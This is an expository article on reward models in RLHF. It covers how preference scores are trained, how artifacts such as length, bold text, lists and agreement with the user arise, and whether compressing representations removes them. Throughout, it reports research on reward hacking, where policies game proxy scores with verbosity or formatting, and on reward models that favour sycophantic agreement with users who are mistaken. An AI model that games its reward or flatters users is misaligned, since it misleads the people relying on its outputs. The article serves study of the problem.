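# Artifacts in reward models, and whether compressing representations removes them

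## How a reward model turns a response into a score

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, which scores how good the response is. Developers train it on human choices between pairs of responses, then use its scores to improve a language model. If the responses people preferred also happened to be longer or more confident in tone, the reward model may learn to score length or confidence. An artifact is a property like these that predicts people's choices in the training data but is not a reason to prefer a response.

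Just before scoring, the reward model represents the prompt and response as a long list of numbers. Some researchers have proposed compressing this list, hoping to remove the artifacts while keeping the information the model needs to rank responses. Whether that is reasonable depends on how the model turns the list into a score and what it learns to encode in the list during training.

### From a human choice to a score

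Reward models became widely known through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to build its InstructGPT models in three steps. They fine-tuned a language model on answers written by people, trained a reward model on people's comparisons of the model's outputs, and then trained the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scored higher. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that RLHF is now one part of a larger set of techniques. When a program can check an answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, developers can reward correctness directly. Learned reward models matter most for qualities that no program checks, such as helpfulness or tone.

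A reward model is trained on preference pairs, each made up of two responses to one prompt and a label showing which one a person preferred. In their survey for statisticians, also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) use as an example a pair from PRISM, a dataset of preferences from 1,500 people in 75 countries. The prompt asks who the South African president is. One response is just "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change, and advises the user to check a recent source. The person preferred the Ramaphosa response.

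Labels like this one are noisy. Ouyang and colleagues asked their labelers to rank four to nine responses per prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. Two labelers agreed on a pair about 73% of the time. The reward models agreed with labelers about as often, 72% of the time for labelers whose data they had trained on and 70% for other labelers.

To build the reward model, developers usually take a trained language model and remove its last layer, which would have predicted the next word. What remains turns the prompt and response into a vector h, the embedding. In a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model h has 4,096 coordinates. A new last layer, the reward head, multiplies each coordinate by a weight and adds up the results:

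r = w·h + b

Here w is the vector of weights, b is a constant, and r is the score. In most reward models, training adjusts the whole network along with the head, so the embedding comes to encode whatever helps predict the labels.

The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects scores to choices. If the two responses score r₁ and r₂, the probability that a person prefers the first is

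p = sigmoid(r₁ − r₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a one-point lead gives 0.73 and a three-point lead gives 0.95. The training loss for a pair is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the person's choice. The loss is small when the preferred response leads by a wide margin and large when it trails. Training lowers the average loss over all pairs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as "logistic regression on reward differences".

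Because only the difference between scores matters, b cancels out, as does any amount the model adds to the score of every response to the same prompt. A score of 1.2 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the score of another response to that prompt.

### What the loss rewards

In a simplified example, the embedding has two coordinates. The first is 1 if the response names the right president and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 if the response is long and 0 if it is short. With b set to 0.2, we can compare two reward heads, one that uses both coordinates and one that uses only length.

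| Response | h | Score with w = (0.6, 0.4) | Score with w = (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and correct (preferred) | (1, 1) | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Short and wrong (rejected) | (0, 0) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Short and correct | (1, 0) | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Long and wrong | (0, 1) | 0.6 | 1.2 |

On the PRISM pair, shown in the first two rows, both heads score the preferred response one point higher, so both give the person's choice a 73% probability and incur a loss of 0.31. A reward model that scores correctness therefore looks the same on this pair as one that scores length. The heads differ only on the last two rows, where the mixed head gives the short correct response a 55% chance of being preferred and the length-only head gives it 27%.

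If all the training pairs are like the first, training does not separate correctness from length either. One step of gradient descent changes the weights by an amount proportional to (1 − p)(h₁ − h₂), where h₁ belongs to the preferred response. In the example, h₁ − h₂ is (1, 1), so the weights for correctness and length rise equally. With a step size of 1, they go from (0.6, 0.4) to about (0.87, 0.67), and the loss falls to 0.19.

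Real datasets also contain short correct responses and long wrong ones, which help training separate the weight on length from the weight on correctness. The separation is complete only if the embedding captures every aspect of quality that correlates with length. Otherwise, length still helps predict which response wins, and putting weight on it lowers the loss. For example, if the longer response wins 60% of the time and the model has no other information, ignoring length gives an average loss of 0.693. The best weight on length scores the longer response 0.405 points higher and reduces the loss to 0.673. The gain is small, but no term in the loss penalizes the model for relying on a coincidental correlation.

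A reward model that uses such a cue is therefore relying on a real pattern in its training data. *Patterning in Practice* (2026), a paper on removing such biases from reward models, also notes that the surface cues these models learn to exploit predict the chosen response in the data they learned from. The problem is that the label records which response was chosen but not why.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, measured something similar in generative reward models, which write a critique of both responses before choosing the better one. They compared these critiques with human critiques of the same pairs. Among mainstream models, 20–30% of correct choices came with a flawed critique, and for one 7-billion-parameter model the figure was 44%. The measure is rough because another language model judged how closely the critiques matched,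 and a sound reason missing from the human critique could count as a flaw. Still, with only two possible answers, a model can often choose correctly for the wrong reason, and when a reward model outputs only a score, there is no critique to check for this.

### Using the score

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N selection, which leaves the language model unchanged. The language model generates N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score.

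Reinforcement learning does change it. The language model, which in this setting goes by the name of policy, writes responses, receives their scores, and shifts its probabilities toward responses like those that scored well. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. They measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give every response the same probability and grows as their probabilities separate. The policy then maximizes

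average score − τ × KL divergence

where τ sets the price of moving.

Picking the highest-scoring of many samples and training with reinforcement learning both lead to responses unlike the ones in the reward model's training pairs. A training pair typically holds two ordinary samples from a language model. The highest scorer out of 8,192 samples is rare, and the reward model may not have been trained on any comparison between two such responses. Reinforcement learning can go further, because each update starts from a policy that earlier updates have already shifted, so the policy may become likely to write responses that the original model would almost never have written. A response can score high because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, so searching harder for high scores also turns up more overrated responses.

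A policy is reward hacking when it raises its score in this way without improving by the standard the score is meant to represent. Liu and colleagues list repetitive, overly verbose and stylistically exaggerated outputs among the usual forms of reward hacking. They also conclude that accuracy on held-out preference pairs is not enough to show that a reward model is safe to optimize against, because those pairs come from the same distribution as the training pairs and the optimized responses do not.

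Measuring reward hacking directly would take a great many human judgments. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, called the gold model. The experimenters used its labels on pairs of responses to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then used a proxy's scores to select responses or train a model, and measured the gold score at every stage.

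In these experiments the proxy score kept climbing while the gold score rose at first and then fell. For best-of-N, with d standing for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed the curve

gold score = d(α − βd)

with α and β fitted to each proxy. It peaks at d = α/2β, and by twice that distance the whole gain has gone. Larger proxies had a smaller β and so a later, higher peak.

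Gao and colleagues distinguish two reasons a high score can overstate quality. The first is random noise in the score. If the error varies as much from response to response as true quality does, and both follow a bell curve, then a response that scores two points above average is on average only one point better. Quality still rises with the score, so this noise cannot explain the fall in quality. They attribute the fall mainly to responses outside the range of the training data, and their example is an artifact. Suppose longer answers were always better in the training data. The reward model learns that more length is always good, and selection then favors answers so long that the extra words no longer help. They also report seeing policies produce very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

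Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) applied the same design at present-day scale in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 training comparisons. They tested best-of-N and a mathematical reweighting of sampled responses, but did not train a policy by reinforcement learning. The highest gold score that best-of-N could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which rises by only 40% over that 500-fold range. More data of the same kind delays the point at which optimization stops helping, but each further delay takes far more comparisons than the one before.

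A gold-reward simulation cannot detect artifacts that the gold model and the proxy share. The simulation treats the gold model's scores as true quality, so if the gold model overrates long answers, a proxy that learns to overrate them too will look accurate. Gao and colleagues acknowledge the more general limitation that their setting does not cover the gap between labels and what people actually want.

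### Entropy and mutual information

Claims about compression concern how much information a representation keeps, usually measured in bits. The entropy of an uncertain outcome is the average number of bits needed to specify it. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, while a flip of a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.47 bits because its outcome is easier to predict.

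Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces the entropy of another. Suppose a friend tosses a fair coin out of sight and reports the result, but gets it wrong one time in ten. The entropy of the toss is 1 bit before the report and 0.47 bits after it. The report therefore carries 0.53 bits of information about the toss, while a report on some other coin would carry none.

Like the toss, a preference label has an entropy of at most 1 bit if the two responses appear in random order. The earlier cue, that the longer response wins 60% of the time, carries 0.03 bits of information about the label. This is the same as the fall in the loss from 0.693 to 0.673, expressed in bits, since a loss of 0.693 corresponds to 1 bit. A response contains much more information. Aouad and colleagues sampled 600 responses to each training prompt, and identifying one of 600 equally likely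 responses takes 9.2 bits. An embedding with thousands of coordinates can easily hold more than this, and most of that information has no bearing on which response a person would choose.

Compression replaces the embedding with a representation that keeps less information, and the methods differ in how they select what to drop. An information bottleneck is a training objective that favors representations that predict the label and penalizes any other information they keep about the input. *InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) brought this method to reward models. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which embeddings vary most and keeps only the first few. A top-K code describes the embedding as a combination of features from a large dictionary, keeps the K features with the largest activations and sets the rest to zero.

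## What counts as an artifact

Counting can show that a property of responses predicts the preference label, but not whether that property is a reason to prefer a response or only an artifact. Researchers have proposed at least four ways to tell the difference, which give different answers for common properties such as bulleted lists and agreement with the user.

A nuisance feature, unlike an artifact, carries no information about the label. An example is probably whether a response has an even number of commas. Putting weight on an artifact lowers the training loss, while putting weight on a nuisance feature lowers it only by chance in a small dataset. A shortcut is an artifact that a reward model actually uses in its scores. Two reward models trained on the same preference pairs have the same artifacts in their training data but may learn different shortcuts.

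In a blog post connecting reward hacking with shortcut learning in classifiers, Deng and Yang (2024) trace spurious correlations to an "irrelevant or secondary variable" that is associated with the label. Secondary variables cause much more dispute than irrelevant ones, because something like length can be both a minor reason to prefer a response and a misleading cue.

### Irrelevant once other features are known

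Suppose people compare a long response with a short one in 100 pairs. In 40 pairs only the long response is correct, and it always wins. In 20 only the short one is correct, and it always wins. In the other 40 both are correct, and each wins half the time. The long response wins 60 of the 100 pairs, even though nobody cared about length and it doesn't predict the winner when both responses are correct.

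The statistical definition generalizes this example. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, start from a list of measurable features φ₁, …, φ_K, such as length and expressed confidence. A feature φᵢ is spurious if knowing it does not change the expected true reward R once the prompt x and all the other features are known:

E[R | x, all features] = E[R | x, all features except φᵢ]

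*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses a similar condition, in which the true reward is independent of spurious attributes given the question and the attributes that cause quality.

Whether a feature counts as an artifact depends on which other features are on the list. If we leave out correctness in the example, length becomes relevant because it carries information that no other listed feature supplies. The answer also depends on whose preferences and which responses we measure. Lamparth and colleagues cite a finding that a rule favoring neutral responses over informative ones matches 58.0% of the relevant human labels in PRISM, the dataset behind the president example, but 40.8% in data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers.

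The definition also requires that each feature can vary while the others stay fixed. Length and exclamation marks are not fully separable, because a response cannot contain more exclamation marks than characters. If the prompt and the other features completely determined a feature, it would automatically count as spurious. The definition is also difficult to apply because R is unknown and many versions of it fit the preference data.

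### Independent of the prompt

*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) defines artifacts by their relation to the prompt instead of listing features. Its causal graph has two possible influences on the label. The contextual signal S depends on the prompt and both responses, and represents how well each response meets the request. The artifact A depends only on the two responses, and includes length, bold text and stock phrases such as "Sure, here is the response:". A good reward model's score should depend on S and not on A, but ordinary training pairs do not always separate the two, just as the president pair did not separate correctness from length.

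Their remedy, the robust reward model (RRM), adds pairs that contain responses to other prompts:

1. Shuffle the dataset twice and line up the copies, so that each prompt comes with its own two responses and four responses to other prompts.
2. Form all 15 pairs from these six responses. One is the original pair and 14 are new.
3. In the eight new pairs that match one of the prompt's own responses with a response to another prompt, label the prompt's own response as the winner, even if a person rejected it in the original pair.
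4. In the six new pairs where both responses belong to other prompts, label the result a tie.

The shuffling balances any property that belongs to the response alone. Each response wins four of the new pairs under its own prompt and loses four under other prompts, so a long response with bold text appears equally often as a winner and as a loser. A reward model that ignores the prompt therefore gives winners and losers the same average score across these pairs. Because the loss curve is convex, the model's average loss cannot fall below 0.693, the loss from guessing. To get a lower loss, its scores have to depend on whether the response fits the prompt.

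The balance is incomplete because the original pairs stay in the training set. If the longer response wins 60% of those, it wins about 51% of the nine pairs per prompt that have a winner. A model could also learn to prefer on-topic responses and, when both are on topic, the longer one, since none of the new pairs contains two on-topic responses. *RRM* includes a proof that training on the augmented data leaves no causal arrow from A to the label. Lamparth and colleagues note that this guarantee holds only under the assumed graph and the rule that a response to another prompt always loses.

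Liu and colleagues started with 700,000 preference pairs and a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. Most of the pairs they added were too easy to be useful, so they ran an ordinary reward model on a random half of them and kept those where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. This left 2.4 million pairs in total. In the original data, the chosen response was longer than the rejected one in about 60% of pairs, but in the final set the chosen responses were shorter on average.

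Both reward models were tested on RewardBench, a set of response pairs in which the better response is known. Each model also labeled pairs for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reinforcement learning loop. GPT-4 then compared each resulting policy's answers with reference answers on the AlpacaEval-2 benchmark, and the results were statistically corrected for answer length.

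| Measure | Ordinary reward model | RRM |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench average | 80.6% | 84.2% |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 51.5% | 65.6% |
| RewardBench, safety | 78.5% | 83.9% |
| RewardBench, reasoning | 94.6% | 90.6% |
| Length-corrected win rate of DPO policy | 33.5% | 52.5% |
| Average response length of DPO policy | 2,416 characters | 1,723 characters |

The tied pairs contributed little, since the win rate was still 51.7% without them. In another test, the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" was added to 10% of the chosen responses before training, and later to some of the candidates for best-of-N selection. RRM selected fewer responses with the phrase than the ordinary reward model did. This is good evidence that the method weakens a prompt-independent cue, although a planted phrase is the kind of artifact that best fits the definition.

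Some prompt-independent properties are good reasons to prefer a response. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an assistant should be safe whatever the prompt. Under their rules, an unsafe response can win because it is on topic, or tie with a safe one. With a smaller Gemma model, safety accuracy did not improve and reasoning accuracy fell from 72.3% to 70.1%.

The definition also misses artifacts that depend on the prompt. Flattery often means agreeing with what the user has just claimed, so we cannot identify it from the response alone. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) uses a stricter definition, which requires an artifact to be statistically independent of the prompt and of the intention behind it. Length rarely meets this requirement, because people who ask for an essay get longer responses than people who ask for a date.

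### Changing one property at a time

A third approach asks what would happen to the score if one property changed and everything else stayed the same. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) calls a reward model r counterfactually invariant to a property Z if

r(T(z)) = r(T(z′)) for all values z and z′

where T(z) is the prompt and response as they would have been if Z had the value z. An artifact is then a property to which the reward model should be invariant. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) makes this invariance a training goal.

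Comparing the average scores of long and short responses does not test whether a reward model is invariant to length, because long responses may also be correct more often. Suppose a reward head gives 1 point for correctness and nothing for length. In the 100 pairs above, it scores the long response one point higher in 40 pairs and one point lower in 20, so long responses lead by 0.2 points on average. Yet lengthening a response without changing its correctness would not change its score. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines a reward model's sensitivity to a property as the average change in score when only that property changes.

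Reber and colleagues ask a language model to rewrite each response to change the property under study. The rewriter also tends to fix typos and tidy the grammar, which can affect the score. They therefore have the response rewritten a second time to restore the original property, and compare the two rewrites. Both have clean grammar, so that difference cancels out. The method gives an unbiased estimate of the property's effect if the side effects do not depend on the direction of the rewrite and if they add to the score separately from the property.

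*DynaCF* (2026) applies a similar test to individual preference pairs. It rewrites the chosen response to neutralize formatting, wordiness or tone, then measures how much its lead over the rejected response changes and whether the ranking flips.

These tests show which properties change a score, but not whether they should. Making a correct answer wrong also changes its score, for example, and that change is appropriate. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used human judgments to decide which changes were appropriate. They made pairs of answers that differed mainly in length, list structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness, then had three people vote on 100 pairs for each property. Across all five properties, the models disagreed with the majority vote 39.4% of the time. The reward models disagreed on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness,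 but on only about 15% for list structure.

An edit may still change more than the attribute it is named for. In the sample pair for length, the short response lists better heart health, stronger muscles and less stress as benefits of exercise. The long response adds jogging and cycling, a minimum of 30 minutes a day, resistance training and cortisol levels. A reward model that scores the long response higher may be responding to the added information rather than its length.

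### What the designers want

The fourth definition, from *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025), makes the value judgment explicit by dividing properties into target features, which the designers want the reward model to learn, and spoiler features, which it learns by accident. GPT-4 Turbo labeled each response for 19 features in a dataset of 160,800 response pairs that Anthropic had collected to make models helpful and harmless. Helpfulness and harmlessness were the targets, and the other 17 features, including eloquence and positive sentiment, were spoilers.

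They then fitted a regression that predicts a reward model's score from these labels. Before training on the dataset, the reward model scored harmless responses 0.85 points lower than harmful ones whose other labels were the same. Afterward it scored them 2.09 points higher, so training strengthened the effect of harmlessness, a target. The advantage for eloquence, a spoiler, fell from 1.40 to 0.81 points but did not disappear.

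In a test of sensitivity to style, another language model rewrote 1% of the pairs without changing their meaning. The reward model's agreement with the human choices fell by three points, to 71%. Only changes in how positive the text sounded had a statistically significant effect. When the chosen response became less positive, the odds that the reward model would switch to disagreeing with the person rose by 13%.

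Unlike the prompt-based definition, this approach can count safety as a good reason and flattery as a bad one. But its results depend on the designers' list. Revel and colleagues have no systematic way to find spoiler features, and some of their labels changed when a different language model assigned them. Their two-way division is also crude, because with only two targets, breaking privacy counts as a spoiler even though they consider a penalty for it desirable.

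### In the text, in the embedding and in the score

An artifact can be present in a response without affecting its score. Bold text is present if the response contains the formatting marks. It is readable if a small classifier, called a probe, can detect it from the embedding alone. The reward head uses it only if adding or removing the bolding changes the embedding in a way that changes the score.

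The head computes the score as r = w·h + b, so a change in h affects the score only to the extent that it points along w. An embedding with 4,096 coordinates has 4,095 independent directions at right angles to w. Information in those directions can be readable from the embedding without affecting the score. In the two-coordinate example from earlier, where the second coordinate records length, a head with w = (1, 0) gives length no weight, even though length can be read directly from the embedding.

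A successful probe is therefore not evidence of a shortcut. Deleting the length coordinate in this example would remove information about length but leave every score unchanged. The embedding is still not safe for other uses, though, because a new head trained on it could learn to use length.

### Bold text, lists and emojis

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, traced formatting preferences from preference data to reward models to policies. They first measured length and six other patterns in four datasets. Human voters in Chatbot Arena mildly favored formatting. Lists appeared in 38.8% of preferred responses versus 31.7% of the others, and bold text in 7.6% versus 4.5%. In AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 was the judge, bold text appeared in 42.8% of preferred responses versus 16.8% of the others.

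These counts show that formatting predicts the label, but that may be because better responses have more formatting. To test whether models respond to the formatting itself, Zhang and colleagues removed each pattern from responses that had it, making 200 pairs per pattern that were otherwise identical. They expected an unbiased model to choose the formatted version 50% of the time.

| Model | Bold | List | Emoji |
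|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% |

The last three are open reward models. FsfairX gave lower scores to responses with emojis, and emojis were slightly more common in the rejected responses in its training data. Other researchers made OffsetBias by training FsfairX further on data meant to remove several biases, but not format bias. OffsetBias had a weaker preference for bold text than FsfairX and a stronger one for lists.

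Zhang and colleagues' reward model learned a shortcut from very little data. When trained on pairs with no bold text or lists, it chose the version with a list 51% of the time. When they added pairs in which the version with a list was always preferred, amounting to 0.7% of the data, that rose to 77.5%. The same share of bold pairs raised the rate for bold text from 57.5% to 88%. Policies trained on the biased reward models then used more bold text and lists, especially when training repeatedly sampled and scored new responses.

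Deleting all pairs with bold text or lists brought the preferences for both close to 50%, but it removed 57% of the data, and accuracy on RewardBench's chat pairs fell from 98.3% to 92.2%. Training a second reward head to absorb the formatting worked better. The preferences were then 50.5% for bold text and 53% for lists, and chat accuracy was 97.2%.

The 50% standard treats formatting as an artifact. This makes sense for bold text scattered over a paragraph, but less sense for a recipe, where numbered steps make the response easier to follow.

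### Hard cases

The four definitions agree about a stock opening phrase. They disagree about the following properties when those properties predict the label.

| Property | Statistical | Prompt-independent | Counterfactual | Designers' choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe content | Reason | Artifact | Reason | Reason |
| Length that comes with useful detail | Artifact if detail is on the list of features | Artifact | Depends on the edit | Usually artifact |
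| Agreeing with a user who is right | Artifact if correctness is on the list | Not an artifact | No clean edit exists | Usually artifact |
| Length that annotators like for its own sake | Reason, if their taste defines quality | Artifact | Reason, if people judge the edit | Designers decide |

Length is hard to classify because a word count includes both useful detail and padding. Lamparth and colleagues describe length as partly informative, since longer responses can be more comprehensive, so their definition usually classes it as relevant. But length is also linked to hedging and flattery. They regard any two-way split as a rough summary, because properties are informative to different degrees. It would be more precise to call only the length beyond what the content needs an artifact, but a word count can't measure that.

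Lists and bold text raise a different problem, because people seem to like them. In the training data that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, annotators chose the structured response 65.5% of the time when only one response had structure. A reward model that gives some credit for lists may accurately reflect those annotators' preferences. Zhang and colleagues argue that this preference can still cause problems, because a policy can add formatting much more easily than it can improve its content. Optimization may therefore exploit a property even when it is a good reason to prefer a response, if the reward model keeps rewarding it past the point where people would.

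Hedging is useful only when there is something to be uncertain about. Advice to check a recent source helps in an answer about who holds office, but it is padding in an answer to 2 + 2. If artifacts are defined independently of the prompt, this advice counts as an artifact in both answers. Removing it also changes how strongly the response makes its claim, so the edit is not purely stylistic.

Agreement with the user is a similar case. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) used prompts containing a user's mistake and, for each one, scored 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. Agreement is clearly the wrong thing to reward there. But when the user is right, no edit can remove the agreement from a correct response and keep it correct, so a reward model that penalized all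 agreement would also penalize correct answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) therefore measures agreement with correct and incorrect users separately.

The hardest case to classify is an annotator who really prefers long answers. Given the same training data, a reward model's preference for length is legitimate if the model is meant to predict that annotator's choices, but an artifact if it is meant to find accurate answers or to please users who would rather read less.

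## What preference information is, and how its loss is measured

Compression is meant to remove artifacts while keeping preference information, which is any information in a representation about which of two responses a person preferred. It has several definitions, and a compressed representation can keep all of it under one definition while losing much of it under another. The usual definitions all include artifacts, because artifacts also help predict which response the person preferred.

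### Three definitions

Let Y be the label of a preference pair and Z the representation of its two responses. The preference information in Z is the mutual information

I(Z; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z)

where H(Y) is the label's entropy of 1 bit and H(Y | Z) is the average entropy that remains once we know Z.

Mutual information is hard to estimate for a vector with thousands of coordinates, but a reward model's loss gives a lower bound. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* derives this bound from the fact that a reward head's predictions cannot have a lower average loss than the true probabilities given Z. I(Z; Y) is therefore at least H(Y) minus the average loss. If H(Y) is 0.693 nats and the loss on new pairs is 0.50, the representation carries at least 0.693 − 0.50 = 0.193 nats of information, or 0.28 bits. It may carry more in a form that a linear head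 cannot use.

Sufficiency is a stricter, all-or-nothing condition. Z is sufficient if, once we know Z, the rest of the embedding would not change our estimate of the label, so that I(Z; Y) equals the preference information in the full embedding. If the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right, the true score of each response is sufficient. In principle, then, we can compress each response to a single number without losing preference information, but finding that number is the original problem of reward modeling.

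Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score. It depends only on the order of the scores, so it can stay the same while mutual information falls. Suppose people choose the better response 95% of the time in half of the pairs and 60% of the time in the other half. An embedding that records which response is better, and by how much, allows an accuracy of 77.5% and carries 0.37 bits about the label. A one-bit code that records only which response is better allows the same accuracy but carries 0.23 bits. A head trained on this code gives every better response a lead of 1.24 points, although the correct lead is 2.94 in the first half of the pairs and 0.41 in the second. Reinforcement learning uses the size of these leads, so the lost information can affect the policy.

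### Compression cannot add preference information

If Z depends only on the embedding h of the two responses, with or without added random noise, then

I(h; Y) = I(Z; Y) + I(h; Y | Z)

The last term is the information h still carries about the label once Z is known. It cannot be negative, so I(Z; Y) ≤ I(h; Y), which is the data-processing inequality. The two sides are equal only when Z is sufficient for Y. If developers retrain the whole network along with the compression, the new representation can carry more preference information than the old embedding, but never more than the text of the prompt and responses.

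Compressed reward models can still perform better, for two reasons. First, they fit less noise when data is limited. With 600 preference pairs and 4,096 coordinates, some set of weights will almost always rank every pair as labeled, even if the labels are random. This is much less likely with 20 coordinates. Second, the model may have to score responses that differ from those it was trained on. The full embedding still carries at least as much preference information about the new responses, but the head learned its weights on the old ones, and compression may have removed a cue, such as length, that would now make its scores less accurate.

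Compression helps when data is limited only if the discarded coordinates contributed more noise than information. It helps when the distribution changes only if the discarded cues are the ones that no longer predict preferences.

### Lost distinctions and conflicting preferences

A reward model also has to give each response a single score, which can cause a loss even when the embedding is perfect. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, separate this loss from the loss due to the embedding. They assume that annotators have different tastes, and average their choices into a win rate p for each pair of responses. Because individual choices vary, even a model that predicted every p exactly would have some loss. The excess loss is any loss above that minimum.

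Responses with the same embedding must get the same score. Dong and colleagues therefore define q as the average of p over all pairs that the embedding cannot tell apart. If s is the win rate that the reward model predicts, then

excess loss = average KL(p ‖ q) + average KL(q ‖ s)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two win rates. The split is exact because s is the same for all the pairs averaged into q.

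The first term, the embedding loss, comes from distinctions that the embedding discards. For a given prompt, it equals the preference information lost, measured in natural-log units instead of bits. The second term, the agreement cost, arises when no set of scores can reproduce q.

The simplest case has three responses, A, B and C, and three equal groups of annotators. One group ranks them A > B > C, another B > C > A, and the last C > A > B. Two-thirds of people then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A win rate of 2/3 requires a lead of ln 2, or 0.693 points, so A would have to score that much above B, B above C, and C above A. These leads add up to 2.08, but for any three scores the differences A − B, B − C and C − A add up to zero.

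Dong and colleagues encode the responses in two bits, with A as (1, 0), B as (0, 1) and C as (1, 1). This code distinguishes all three responses, so q equals p and the embedding loss is zero. The best scores are all equal. They predict a win rate of 1/2 for each pair and have an excess loss of

(2/3) ln(4/3) + (1/3) ln(2/3) = 0.057

per pair. Scores that fit A over B and B over C perfectly would do worse, because they give A an 80% chance of beating C when the true rate is 33%. Their average excess loss is 0.170.

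If we keep only the first bit, A and C have the same code. B beats A one-third of the time and C two-thirds of the time, so its average win rate against the merged pair is 1/2. Since A and C share a code, q is 1/2 between them too. Equal scores therefore reproduce q exactly, and the agreement cost is zero.

| Embedding | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bit | 0.057 | 0 | 0.057 |
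| Two bits | 0 | 0.057 | 0.057 |

Dropping a bit changes where the loss appears without changing its size. But it lowers the best achievable ranking accuracy, since the two-bit code allows the ranking A, B, C, which matches 5/9 of people's choices, while no ranking based on the first bit alone matches more than half. If the gaps between the scores are very small, ranking A, B, C barely increases the loss.

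*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) describes the agreement cost similarly. It splits the log-odds of people's choices into a part that differences between scores can reproduce and a cyclic part that they cannot. In this example, the log-odds are entirely cyclic.

### Is an intermediate dimension best?

Dong and colleagues measured both terms for simulated annotators and three real datasets: joke ratings (Jester), rankings of types of sushi (Sushi), and human preferences between chatbot responses (MT-Bench). They embedded the items with pretrained sentence encoders, grouped those with the same code, and fitted one score per group. As the number of dimensions grew, the embedding loss fell and the agreement term rose. The total was often lowest at an intermediate dimension, though they say only that this may be true for MT-Bench. They conclude that the smallest and largest representations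 can both be suboptimal.

However, a larger embedding cannot raise the lowest achievable loss if it keeps everything in the smaller one and adds a coordinate, as their theory assumes. A reward head can ignore the new coordinate, so every reward available on the smaller embedding is also available on the larger one. Adding the coordinate can therefore increase the lowest agreement cost by at most the amount that it reduces the embedding loss, and in the cycle above the two amounts are equal.

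Their theorem covers only rewards whose predicted win rate for each pair is no further from 1/2 than q is. Because q depends on the embedding, refining the embedding can exclude rewards that were previously allowed. For example, suppose A beats B 90% of the time, and C wins half its comparisons with each of them. If the embedding merges A and C, their average win rate against B is 70%, so the restriction allows them to score up to 0.85 points above B. If the embedding separates all three, C must have the same score as A and as B, so A can no longer score above B.

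| Embedding | Lowest excess loss, restricted rewards | Lowest excess loss, any reward |
|---|---|---|
| A and C merged | 0.068 | 0.068 |
| All separate | 0.123 | 0.049 |

The restriction alone reverses the result. Dong and colleagues call the restriction mild because any reward that reproduces q satisfies it, but when preferences conflict, no reward reproduces q, and the best one may fall outside the class. Their theorem also gives only lower bounds on the loss. Refining the embedding can raise the bound even if the loss falls, because the bound was too loose for the coarse embedding.

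Incomplete fitting is the most likely explanation for the rising total in Dong and colleagues' experiments. They used a step size of 0.05 that shrank over time, and at a given step size a score shared by ten items can move about ten times as far as a score for one item, so coarse codes would approach their best scores sooner. They did not test this, which would require running the fits to convergence. The restriction does not explain the rise, because their appendix describes ordinary gradient descent without it. A complete fit on nested codes could not have produced it either, because the loss they minimized has no false minima. Overfitting is also unlikely, since they report results on the full datasets and overfitting would make those look better.

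The cause is clearer for direct preference optimization, where the policy was kept fixed and the rewards implied by its probabilities were averaged within each group. Suppose the policy wrongly gives one response a two-point lead over another that people like equally. Putting both responses in one group hides the error, while separating them adds 0.43 to the excess loss on that pair. Separating responses can therefore raise the total excess loss because the policy's scores are poor, even though better scores are available.

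These experiments may still reflect a practical problem, because real training is also imperfect. They do not show that discarding information improves the best reward a model could learn.

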